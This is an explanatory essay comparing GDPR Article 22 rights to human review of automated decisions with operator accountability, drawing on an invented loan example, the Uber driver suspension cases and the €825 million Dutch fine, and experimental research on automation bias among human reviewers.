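# Human review rights and operator accountability for automated decisions

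## The two designs and how each is meant to work

An automated decision is one about a person that software makes or largely determines. Lenders refuse credit this way, and insurers, employers and benefit offices use similar systems to sort claims and applications. Some of these decisions are wrong, and the law provides for oversight in two main ways.

A law can give a person affected by an automated decision the right to human review, in which a person (the reviewer) examines the decision and has the power to change it. The best-known example is Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The idea has wide formal support. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, lists the African Union, Canada, China and the United States among the authorities that have endorsed some version of it.

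The alternative, operator accountability, makes the operator bear duties, penalties or damages for what its system does, whether or not a human reviewed the decision. The operator is the organisation that uses the system on other people and benefits from it. The GDPR calls it the "controller", and the EU AI Act calls it the "deployer". The vendor that built the system is often a different firm.

### One refused loan

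In an invented case, Anna applies online for a loan of €10,000. The bank's software matches her to an unpaid debt that belongs to another woman of the same name, scores her as a bad risk and refuses her within a minute, although she would have repaid the loan.

Under a right to human review, the bank has to tell Anna that software made the decision and give her meaningful information about how. She has to suspect a mistake and ask for a review before a bank employee opens the file, sees that the debt is not hers and grants the loan. Until then, the mistake costs Anna. If she has meanwhile borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, she pays the difference, while the bank pays for an hour of the reviewer's time. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage from a breach of the regulation, and holding a stranger's debt against Anna may well be a breach, but she would have to bring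 that claim herself.

Under operator accountability, the bank acts before Anna applies. Because it expects to pay for wrong refusals, it tests how its software matches debts to people and adds a check on dates of birth. The check protects Anna even if she does not know that software was involved. If the bank still wrongly refuses her, it pays damages to her or a fine to the state. Any damages arrive late, and nothing in this design gets her the loan.

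### What Article 22 requires

Article 22(1) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Anna's case qualifies because the bank reached a decision, no human took part in it, and the effect on her was serious enough. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that a credit bureau's score can also count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

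The word "solely" in Article 22 is hard to apply because an operator could try to escape the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every output. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that issued the first guidelines on the rule, rejected this. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) describe the group's standard in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*. Human involvement has to be meaningful, so the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer signs off without examining the case, the review is only nominal and the decision still counts as solely automated. This standard is not in the text of Article 22, though Lazcoz and de Hert think it should be.

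The Working Party also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition. On that reading Anna does not have to object to anything, because the bank may not automate the decision at all unless it fits one of three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the operator;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

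Anna's bank would probably rely on the contract or on her consent. Either way, Article 22(3) requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance for her to give her view, and a way to contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, Article 22(3) does not apply and the statute determines the safeguards, which matters a good deal for public benefits. Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as health data and ethnicity, requiring the operator to have explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

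Oddly, under this structure Anna loses the right under Article 22(3) to demand a human review after a refusal if the bank has an employee properly assess each application beforehand. The decision is then no longer solely automated, even though Anna may never hear about the employee's assessment.

The rule predates most of the systems it now governs. France's data protection law of 1978 barred courts and public authorities from basing judgments of human conduct on automatic profiling, and Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to create a right much like today's. Huq (2020) found in *A Right to a Human Decision* that neither law had much practical effect. The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, kept the right and gave it direct legal force.

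### The forms of operator accountability

Operator accountability takes several legal forms rather than resting on a single text like Article 22. These forms differ mainly in what triggers the operator's obligation to pay.

| Form | The operator answers when | In Anna's case |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory duty | it breaks a rule on testing, record-keeping, monitoring or reporting | an authority can fine the bank or halt the system without a complaint from Anna |
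| Negligence | it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused harm | Anna has to prove that a careful bank would have checked the date of birth |
| Strict liability | its system caused the harm, however careful it was | Anna proves the wrong refusal and her loss, and the bank's care is irrelevant |
| Liability for an agent's acts | someone acting on its behalf did wrong within the task it gave them | the bank answers for the software as it would for a loan officer who mixed up two files |
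| Fiduciary duty | it failed in loyalty or care towards someone who depends on it | usually nothing, since a lender owes applicants no such loyalty |

Some of these fit lending badly. Negligence law in many countries seldom compensates a purely financial loss, and banks are mostly free to turn customers away, so Anna could probably recover damages only if a legislature wrote the liability into a statute. Courts developed liability for agents with human employees in mind. Software cannot commit a wrong, so a court has to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been at fault. Fiduciary duty applies to relationships such as the one between an investment adviser and a client. The duty is demanding, and a disloyal fiduciary may have to hand over its profits even if the client lost nothing.

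The two designs overlap because the operator also has the duty to provide a review. Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, and Lazcoz and de Hert report that one of the violations was the lack of proper Article 22(3) safeguards. This is operator accountability for failing to offer review, which is different from accountability for results. A bank that gives Anna a prompt and competent review has met its duty under Article 22(3) even if its software keeps confusing people who share a name.

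### Two formulas and 10,000 decisions

How much a review right achieves depends on three quantities:

**share of wrong decisions corrected = coverage × uptake × correction rate**

Coverage is the share of wrong decisions for which the person has a right to review. Uptake is the share of those people who ask for a review. The correction rate is the share of reviewed wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects.

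Suppose that Anna's bank runs 10,000 applications through its software in a year and wrongly refuses 500 people (all figures are invented). With coverage of 80%, 400 of them have a right to review. If uptake is 10%, 40 ask for one. If reviewers recognise the mistake half the time, 20 people get their loans, which is 4% of those wrongly refused. The other 480 refusals stand. Even with a perfect correction rate, the bank would fix only 40. The share of mistakes fixed is the product of coverage, uptake and the correction rate, so it can never exceed the smallest of the three, which here is uptake.

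The formula also misses everyone the software wrongly approved, because they have no reason to complain. Lazcoz and de Hert take this point from the researcher Reuben Binns, who adds that a successful challenge takes resources that some people have more of than others.

For operator accountability the calculation is the bank's own. It gains from spending on prevention until the next unit costs more than the expected penalty it avoids, where:

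**expected penalty = chance of liability × amount**

Say that each wrong refusal does €1,000 of harm, that courts award exactly that, and that the bank ends up liable for one wrong refusal in five. The expected penalty is then €200 per wrong refusal, and the bank can choose among these measures:

| Measure | Cost | Wrong refusals prevented | Expected penalty avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match debts by date of birth | €10,000 | 200 | €40,000 |
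| Buy a second source of debt records | €20,000 | 150 | €30,000 |
| Have staff check borderline scores | €30,000 | 100 | €20,000 |

The bank buys only the first two, which prevent 350 wrong refusals and leave 150. The staff check would have cost €300 for each refusal it prevented, against €1,000 of harm, so the bank stops too early from the applicants' point of view. An award of €5,000 would lead it to buy the staff check too, because a one-in-five chance of liability would then make the expected penalty equal to the full €1,000 of harm. If the award is €1,000 and the chance of liability drops to one in 25, the expected penalty is only €40. That is too low to justify even the date-of-birth check, so all 500 wrong refusals go ahead.

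So the better result for accountability depends heavily on that one-in-five chance. Where only individuals can sue, the chance depends on uptake, because Anna has to notice the mistake, find a lawyer and prove her case. A regulator that can inspect the bank's records does not have to wait for her. The result also depends on the form of liability. A bank that has taken every step a court considers reasonable owes nothing for the remaining 150 refusals under negligence, but still expects to pay €30,000 for them under strict liability.

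Real oversight has to find errors, correct wrong decisions, and lead the operator to change or stop the system. In the example, the reviewers found 20 errors and corrected all 20, but the matching rule would stay the same unless somebody at the bank counted the reversals and asked why they kept happening. Liability led the bank to change the system before most of the errors occurred, but it did not get loans for the 150 people who were still wrongly refused. If the bank used both designs together, and review worked as poorly as before, six of those 150 people would get loans.

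### Where scholars disagree

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a right to a human decision, but limits his argument to decisions by the state. He considers several reasons for such a right, including accuracy and the person's interest in taking part, and finds that none supports a general right. Human judgment can be worse than a machine's. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes under community pressure and went back to human choices, which had a far lower hit rate. Huq takes seriously the possibility of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but he suggests frequent audits as a remedy, since individuals may be "too erratic and uncertain a safeguard".

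He would replace the right with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which at a minimum means a system that does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. The 10% uptake in the loan example illustrates his worry. But his substitute has a similar difficulty. Anna cannot tell from one refusal whether the software is well calibrated, so someone with access to thousands of decisions would have to check for her. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, would keep an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, alongside system-wide rules.

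Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, object to the way lawmakers add humans to machines, which more than forty government policies already do by Ben Green's count. The paper takes no side on whether a human or a machine should decide. Lawmakers tend to assume that the pair will combine the strengths of both, which Crootof and her co-authors call the "MABA-MABA trap", from "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A combined system can fail in its own ways, for example because the reviewer is untrained or the screen leaves out an important fact. A reviewer who sees only Anna's score will never discover that the debt is someone else's. Crootof and her co-authors want the law to specify the human's job, whether correcting errors, giving reasons or taking responsibility, and then to regulate the whole arrangement around that job.

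This argument also counts against careless liability rules. If blame tends to fall on the human in control, a car maker has a reason to hand control to the driver just before a crash. By the same logic, a bank would have a reason to have a junior employee sign every refusal.

Lazcoz and de Hert would keep human reviewers but give them a different purpose. They regard Article 22 of the GDPR as a right that individuals have been unable to enforce, and they would treat human intervention as part of the operator's accountability under Articles 5(2) and 24, which require the operator to comply and to be able to prove it. The operator would do so through the data protection impact assessment, a study of risks that Article 35 requires before this kind of processing begins and that the operator must keep up to date.

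Lazcoz and de Hert's best argument is that only a pattern across many files can show whether reviewers agree with the software after thinking about it or out of habit. If the assessment shows that reviewers routinely apply the output, and the operator cannot remedy this, then the decisions are solely automated, and unlawful unless an exception covers them. The operator's records of what its reviewers do would then directly affect whether it may use the system. They acknowledge the weakness that operators mainly assess themselves, so much depends on whether data protection authorities check.

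## Uber drivers and the enforcement of Article 22

In 2020 two groups of Uber drivers challenged the company for deactivating their accounts. Deactivated drivers cannot take rides, so they immediately lose their income from Uber. One group, in France, complained to a data protection authority, and the other, mostly from Britain, sued. Both cases ended up in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and both depended on Article 22.

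### The complaint and the lawsuits

Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports that Uber had suspended the French drivers on suspicion of fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to increase the fare. More than 170 of them complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The CNIL's notice, *Automated decisions* (2026), dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment takes the lead, so the CNIL passed the file to the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. According to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, the Dutch regulator began investigating in April 2021.

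The lawsuit began in October 2020. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes claims by three UK drivers, represented by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, and one driver from Lisbon. Uber disputed that the decisions were "solely" automated, telling the court that an "Operational Risk team" took the decision to cut drivers off, as EU Law Analysis (2021) reports. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court mostly sided with Uber. Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands* reports that the court ordered the company to share some of the data behind two drivers' suspensions, but did not accept that the suspensions had happened without human input and awarded no damages.

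Drivers did much better in a separate case that year because Uber failed to appear. The same court issued a default judgment ordering Uber to reinstate and compensate six drivers. ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm* reports that the order carried a penalty of €5,000 a day, up to €150,000. International Employment Lawyer reported that Uber would contest the judgment. With no defence before it, the court had no occasion to examine what Uber's staff had done, so the judgment is poor evidence of what Article 22 achieves in a contested case.

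### How the court tested the human part

The drivers who lost in March 2021 appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three rulings. The most relevant here (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793) concerned four drivers whom Uber had permanently removed for alleged fraud. In another, six Uber drivers sought access to their data, and in the third (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:804), three drivers sought similar information from Ola, a rival ride-hailing company.

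*Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, sets out the process Uber described. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two members of the operational risk team then confirmed or ruled out fraud, and Uber's internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output before doing so. Uber then told each driver that the decision was final and that it would not reactivate the account. Three of the four messages gave no details of what the driver had supposedly done.

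As described, this process meets the Article 29 Working Party's standard, since people with the authority to decide consider all the relevant facts, but the court wanted evidence that they had done so. Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions on three of the drivers, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. Uber also had not made clear the qualifications or knowledge of these employees, who worked in an office in Krakow. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court as saying that their involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The three decisions were therefore solely automated, and Uber had breached Article 22.

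The remaining driver lost. Uber stated that it had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and nobody disputed it. The court found this enough to make real human involvement plausible.

The operator therefore has to show what its reviewers did in the particular case, and a written protocol does not prove that anybody followed it. This test is much harder to pass than a count of the employees in the process, but it is still indirect. An interview is evidence that a human took part, yet a reviewer can listen to a driver and still confirm the software's flag. The team's override rate, the share of flags it rejected, would have been better evidence of whether its members exercised judgment. Neither BDK Advokati nor TaxiPoint mentions this rate. The Dutch regulator has since proposed a stricter standard. In draft guidance from March 2025, it argued that reviewers must have real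 authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land (2026).

The court ruled on how Uber had made its decisions and did not determine whether the drivers had cheated. The ruling therefore neither cleared the three drivers who won nor showed that the fourth was guilty. This is a serious gap in oversight because, after two and a half years of litigation, nobody outside Uber had established whether the software's flags were right.

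In a statement that TaxiPoint reprints, Uber objected that the court had overlooked its safeguards and insisted that people had properly reviewed these cases. It also pointed out that the rulings covered only a few drivers, whom it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

### The right to an explanation

The successful drivers gained a right to information, without which it is hard to contest a decision. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision, but lawyers had long disagreed about what this includes. On a narrow view, the operator only has to describe in general terms how its system works. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, reads the court as also requiring an explanation of the decision itself. Uber had to disclose the factors it considered and their weight at an aggregate level, and a driver had to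 be able to understand the reasons for the decision from this information.

Uber and Ola argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets, and Uber added that fraudsters could use the information to get round its checks. The court accepted that such interests can limit what a company discloses, but found that they could not justify withholding everything.

Metikoš criticises the court's holding that the right in Article 15(1)(h) applies only to solely automated decisions. The court relied on the English and French versions of the text, which Metikoš thinks are just as open to a wider reading. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the narrow reading, one interview with a driver frees an operator from both the prohibition in Article 22 and the duty to give the driver this explanation of the software. The driver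 whom Uber had interviewed lost on both points, but may have had just as much reason to ask how the fraud rules worked.

The other two rulings extended the right well beyond dismissals. The court found that Uber's dynamic pricing affects drivers considerably because the system makes successive decisions with financial consequences for every passenger they carry. Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data to set pay and allocate rides. Ola had to disclose information about its "fraud probability scores" and the earnings profiles it used to allocate work.

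### Daily penalties for silence

On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that, despite the order, Uber still had not properly explained its decisions on two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the union behind the case, reports that Uber had supplied more information about the human review that the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the software. Uber had also argued again that the decisions were not automated. The court considered Uber's explanation for a third driver sufficient, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*.

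By then Uber owed the two drivers €584,000, or 146 days of non-compliance at €4,000 a day. The judge refused to cap the penalty and suggested that Uber might be withholding information on purpose to protect its business model. She thought the daily amount could be enough to make it comply. That seems doubtful for a company of Uber's size, since the penalty comes to about €1.5 million a year and Uber had already let it run for almost five months.

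If the two drivers shared the money equally, each was due €292,000, probably far more than most people could hope to get by complaining about an automated decision. But the money was a penalty on Uber for withholding an explanation. It was unrelated to the income the drivers had lost, and it did not require Uber to take them back.

### The €825 million fine

Meanwhile, the Dutch regulator had dealt with the French complaint in stages. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000 for the automated decisions. Only Meta, which Ireland's regulator fined €1.2 billion in 2023, has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

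The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published the official summary of the case, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the deactivation became permanent if ratings stayed low. The Dutch regulator found that these decisions breached Article 22 and that Uber had breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about them. Toby Sterling of Reuters, who reviewed the decision of 17 August, reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the system flagged drivers for fraud when it classified them as having made needless detours or accepted trips they did not intend to complete.

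Accounts of the period differ. Gore-Langton and The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* give 2020 to 2022. Sterling and the EDPB give 2018 to 2022, which is better supported because Sterling saw the decision and the EDPB's summary is official.

The fine and the 2023 ruling concern different parts of Uber's process.

| Reason | Consequence | Human part | Finding |
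|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Temporary deactivation | None | Regulator: breach |
| Low ratings | Temporary deactivation | None | Regulator: breach |
| Persistently low ratings | Permanent deactivation | None, according to the regulator; Uber disputes this | Regulator: breach |
| Suspected fraud | Permanent deactivation | Two employees of the risk team | Court of Appeal: breach for three drivers, no breach for the one Uber interviewed |

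The regulator did not need to apply the court's subtler test to the temporary suspensions because it found no human involvement in them. Uber told Reuters that such suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently close accounts for fraud without human review. But even a short suspension stops a driver's earnings, and the regulator considered that effect serious enough.

The factual dispute is over ratings. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. However, Gore-Langton reports that Uber said it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. That wording is a journalist's paraphrase, so it is not conclusive, and the courts will probably have to decide the matter.

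Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, which looks extreme, but the 126 covers only one year out of five and excludes drivers the software suspended temporarily. The regulator has published no total, as The Next Web notes, so nobody can calculate an accurate figure per driver.

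The regulator told Reuters that it had set the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, so it did not start from the harm to each driver. PPC Land puts that turnover at about €44.5 billion, which makes the fine about 1.85% of it. The legal maximum is 4%, or roughly €1.78 billion, so the fine was a little under half the maximum.

Uber has appealed, and there is no final ruling. Its challenges to the 2023 and 2024 fines are also still open.

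### What the drivers received, and when

The French drivers waited about six years from their complaint to the fine, and drivers the software suspended in 2018 had waited eight. They receive none of the €825 million, because an administrative fine goes to the state. To recover lost income, they have to sue under Article 82 of the GDPR or national law. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation.

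The British and Portuguese drivers got results faster, with a favourable appeal ruling after two and a half years and an award of penalty money after three. That outcome required a union, a second organisation called Worker Info Exchange, specialist lawyers and an appeal. An ordinary driver could not have managed such a case alone.

A larger claim for money is now before the Dutch courts. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons by the foundation WIE International, describes a collective action for people who have driven for Uber in any of seven European countries since December 2020. The action targets the automated setting of pay and allocation of rides, which the foundation says also breach Article 22. The foundation's economists estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508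 a year. For the UK, they put the share at 66.7% and the average loss at £5,337. These are a claimant's preliminary estimates, which Uber will surely contest. If the action succeeds, Uber would have to compensate drivers for the results of its system, which neither the 2023 rulings nor the fine made it do, but this would not help drivers who lost their accounts because of false fraud flags.

### The rest of the enforcement record

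Uber is unusual in having faced both a court and a regulator over Article 22. The size of its fine is even more unusual, since earlier fines on delivery platforms were far smaller. Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million, and in the summer of 2021 it fined Deliveroo €2.5 million over the company's use of algorithms to manage riders. A court in Milan annulled the Foodinho fine, but Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that annulment in September 2023. Outside platform work, Hamburg's regulator has fined a company over automated credit decisions.

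It is hard to establish how many fines cite Article 22. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, listed 3,039 fines at one count and classed 212 of them as employment cases. Not all of those 212 rest on Article 22, since they include Uber's €290 million fine for data transfers, which had nothing to do with automated decisions. Employment fines that rest on Article 22 therefore make up less than 7% of the total.

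Courts often decide cases about automated decisions without relying on Article 22. Biber (2024) discusses two examples in *Between Humans and Machines*. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch government system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud. The claimants had invoked Article 22, and the court agreed that a risk report significantly affected the person concerned. But it decided the case on the right to private life and left open whether Article 22 applied. In Italy, judges applied principles of administrative law, including transparency, to software that had sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed more than 70 decisions on automated decision-making and found that people often won protection under other parts of the GDPR when Article 22 did not apply. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political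 foundation, found that few workplace cases reach Article 22.

The number of cases may be small partly because people do not know about the right. In a survey the Dutch regulator published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention, according to PPC Land. Many of the rest will not use the right because they will never learn that software made a decision about them.

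Complaints seldom lead to fines either. The privacy group noyb calculates that 1.3% of cases before EU regulators end in a fine, and PPC Land puts the figure for the Netherlands at 0.03% between 2018 and 2023. These figures cover every kind of GDPR case, including many trivial ones, so they don't measure the chance that an operator is fined for a serious breach of Article 22. They still indicate how large fines must be to deter operators. Under the formula from the loan example, an operator with a 1.3% chance of being fined would need to face a fine of about 77 times the harm to have a full incentive to prevent it. A fine of €825 million looks less excessive by that measure, though it will deter other companies only if they think they could face a similar one.

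They may also doubt that the fine will survive. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge. A court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine on OpenAI, and a court in Luxembourg sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator.

### Did the right work, or did the regulator?

Supporters of review rights could cite the Uber case as proof that Article 22 works when it is enforced. Drivers with no power over the company persuaded a court to look beyond Uber's protocols, and Uber had to start explaining itself. The EDPB reports that Uber has now stopped the violations. Uber says its current policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. If so, the complaints have also helped drivers across Europe who never made one.

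A sceptic would reply that the right did little until a regulator fined the operator. The individual drivers lost at first instance, and when they later won, Uber let the daily penalties accumulate. The regulator could examine the whole system and impose a fine large enough to matter to Uber. It could also act against the suspension of drivers who had never heard of Article 22.

The dates do not fit the sceptic's account very well. The conduct covered by the regulator's decision ends in 2022, before the first of the three fines that resulted from the French complaint and before the Court of Appeal's ruling. If Uber changed its system around then, it did so before receiving any penalty in these cases. The investigation and the lawsuits were already under way, so the prospect of a penalty may have prompted the change, but bad publicity or a business reason may have done so instead. The regulator's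 evidence may also simply stop in 2022. The EDPB does not say when the violations ended.

The regulator also depended on the drivers, whose complaint led it to enforce Article 22. The GDPR does not forbid a company to score its drivers or remove those with poor ratings, so without that article the regulator would have needed a different case, perhaps one about transparency alone. It mattered a great deal that Article 22 works as a prohibition, because if drivers had only had a right to ask for a review afterwards, Uber could have kept deactivating accounts automatically and waited to see who objected.

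The sceptic is therefore closer to the truth about what made Uber act, but wrong to treat the right and the penalty as alternatives. Article 22 had its widest effect as a duty on the operator, which a regulator could enforce for everyone. As an individual remedy it was slow, and drivers recovered little of what they had lost. In the contested cases it produced explanations and penalty money for a handful of people, and the only reported order to restore drivers' accounts came in the case Uber did not defend.

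The duty is also narrower than the size of the fine may suggest. Uber broke the law by leaving humans out of the decision, and would have broken it even if every fraud flag had been correct. If a trained employee with real authority now interviews each driver before a deactivation, Uber probably complies with Article 22 even if that employee confirms many false flags. The fine therefore gives Uber a strong reason to employ reviewers but a much weaker one to make its fraud rules more accurate. How much drivers gain from human review depends on how often the reviewers notice that the software is wrong.

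## Experiments and field data on human reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that call for people to oversee government software. He checked the research on whether reviewers notice when software is wrong, as lawmakers who require human review mostly assume, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them.

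### Green's survey and his alternative

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Read literally, they have the same loophole, since even nominal human review takes a decision outside the restriction. Another 14 stress that officials may depart from the software's advice. Most judges and social workers already have that freedom, and Green argues that officials often use it badly. American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

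The evidence on judges is weaker than it looks, since a judge who detains a low-scoring defendant may know something the score leaves out. But such knowledge would not easily explain the racial gap.

The remaining seven documents, which include the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Several add that reviewers should understand how the software works. Explanations of the software's output are supposed to help with this, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

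Green's other main finding is that a human oversight requirement makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It still let judges use the scores in sentencing if they exercised their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence. If it does, it has to be good enough to rely on, and a judge's discretion cannot make it so.

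Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the software is trustworthy and suits the decision. If the agency planned to rely on reviewers, it would have to show in experiments that people can actually oversee the software. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

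Green wants agencies to prove that human oversight improves decisions before they rely on it. His proposal would hold operators accountable before anyone is harmed. It suits a welfare office better than a bank, because a bank doesn't answer to a city council. Green has little evidence so far that the proposal works, so it would not meet the standard he sets for human oversight.

### Automation bias in the laboratory

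Much of the pessimism about reviewers goes back to aviation research from the 1990s. *Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges were always right.

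The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Researchers call these omission errors, because the person does nothing when the machine gives no alert. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students made commission errors, meaning they followed this bad advice, 3.92 times on average, or nearly two-thirds of the time, and only one student never did.

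The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Warning reviewers that a system makes mistakes is therefore probably not enough to make them check it. Wisconsin's court required such a warning, in the form of a list of concerns, alongside COMPAS scores.

Although students with the aid caught far fewer problems when it failed, they did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An operator that looks only at average accuracy would call this a success, but the higher average doesn't help a person whose case is one of the failures.

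### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

Reviewers can also pass on a machine's bias without trusting the machine much. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

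The researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained software to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

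Each of the 1,411 professionals chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, just as readily as the fair one, though neither influenced them much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more than chance. But this was enough to change who got hired or funded. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

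Gaudeul and her co-authors describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and most would have earned more by following it.

The payment scheme makes the result less surprising because it rewarded participants for picking productive applicants. The generic AI was more accurate than the other AI, at about 91% against 85%, although the researchers did not check this on separate test data. A participant who corrected for the discrimination could therefore lose money. Real employers create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI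 interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### What reviewers have to answer for

Accountability might make careless reviewers more careful, depending on what they must answer for. In a simulated flight task reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for narrower goals, such as responding quickly, did not have this effect.

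This detail matters to the choice between a right to review and operator accountability because the operator decides how to assess its reviewers. If the law only requires a human to review each contested decision, the operator meets its duty by completing the reviews, and it may well judge its staff by how many files they close. An operator that is held accountable for wrong decisions has a reason to judge them by accuracy. This experiment suggests that, of these two measures, only accuracy makes people check the machine.

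Other experiments make the effect look less reliable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found no significant improvement when they imposed accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers made this comparison afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result from 52 students who had to identify targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this gap disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

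Accountability can make reviewers look harder, but the Joint Research Centre's study suggests that this is not enough when they lack the information to judge the advice they receive. Its participants had money at stake and still rejected good advice, probably because they could not tell which advice was good.

These experiments all study individuals, and none tests what happens inside a company that faces liability. Managers might respond to liability by rewarding accuracy. They might also punish reviewers whose overrides turn out to be wrong, which would teach other reviewers not to override the software.

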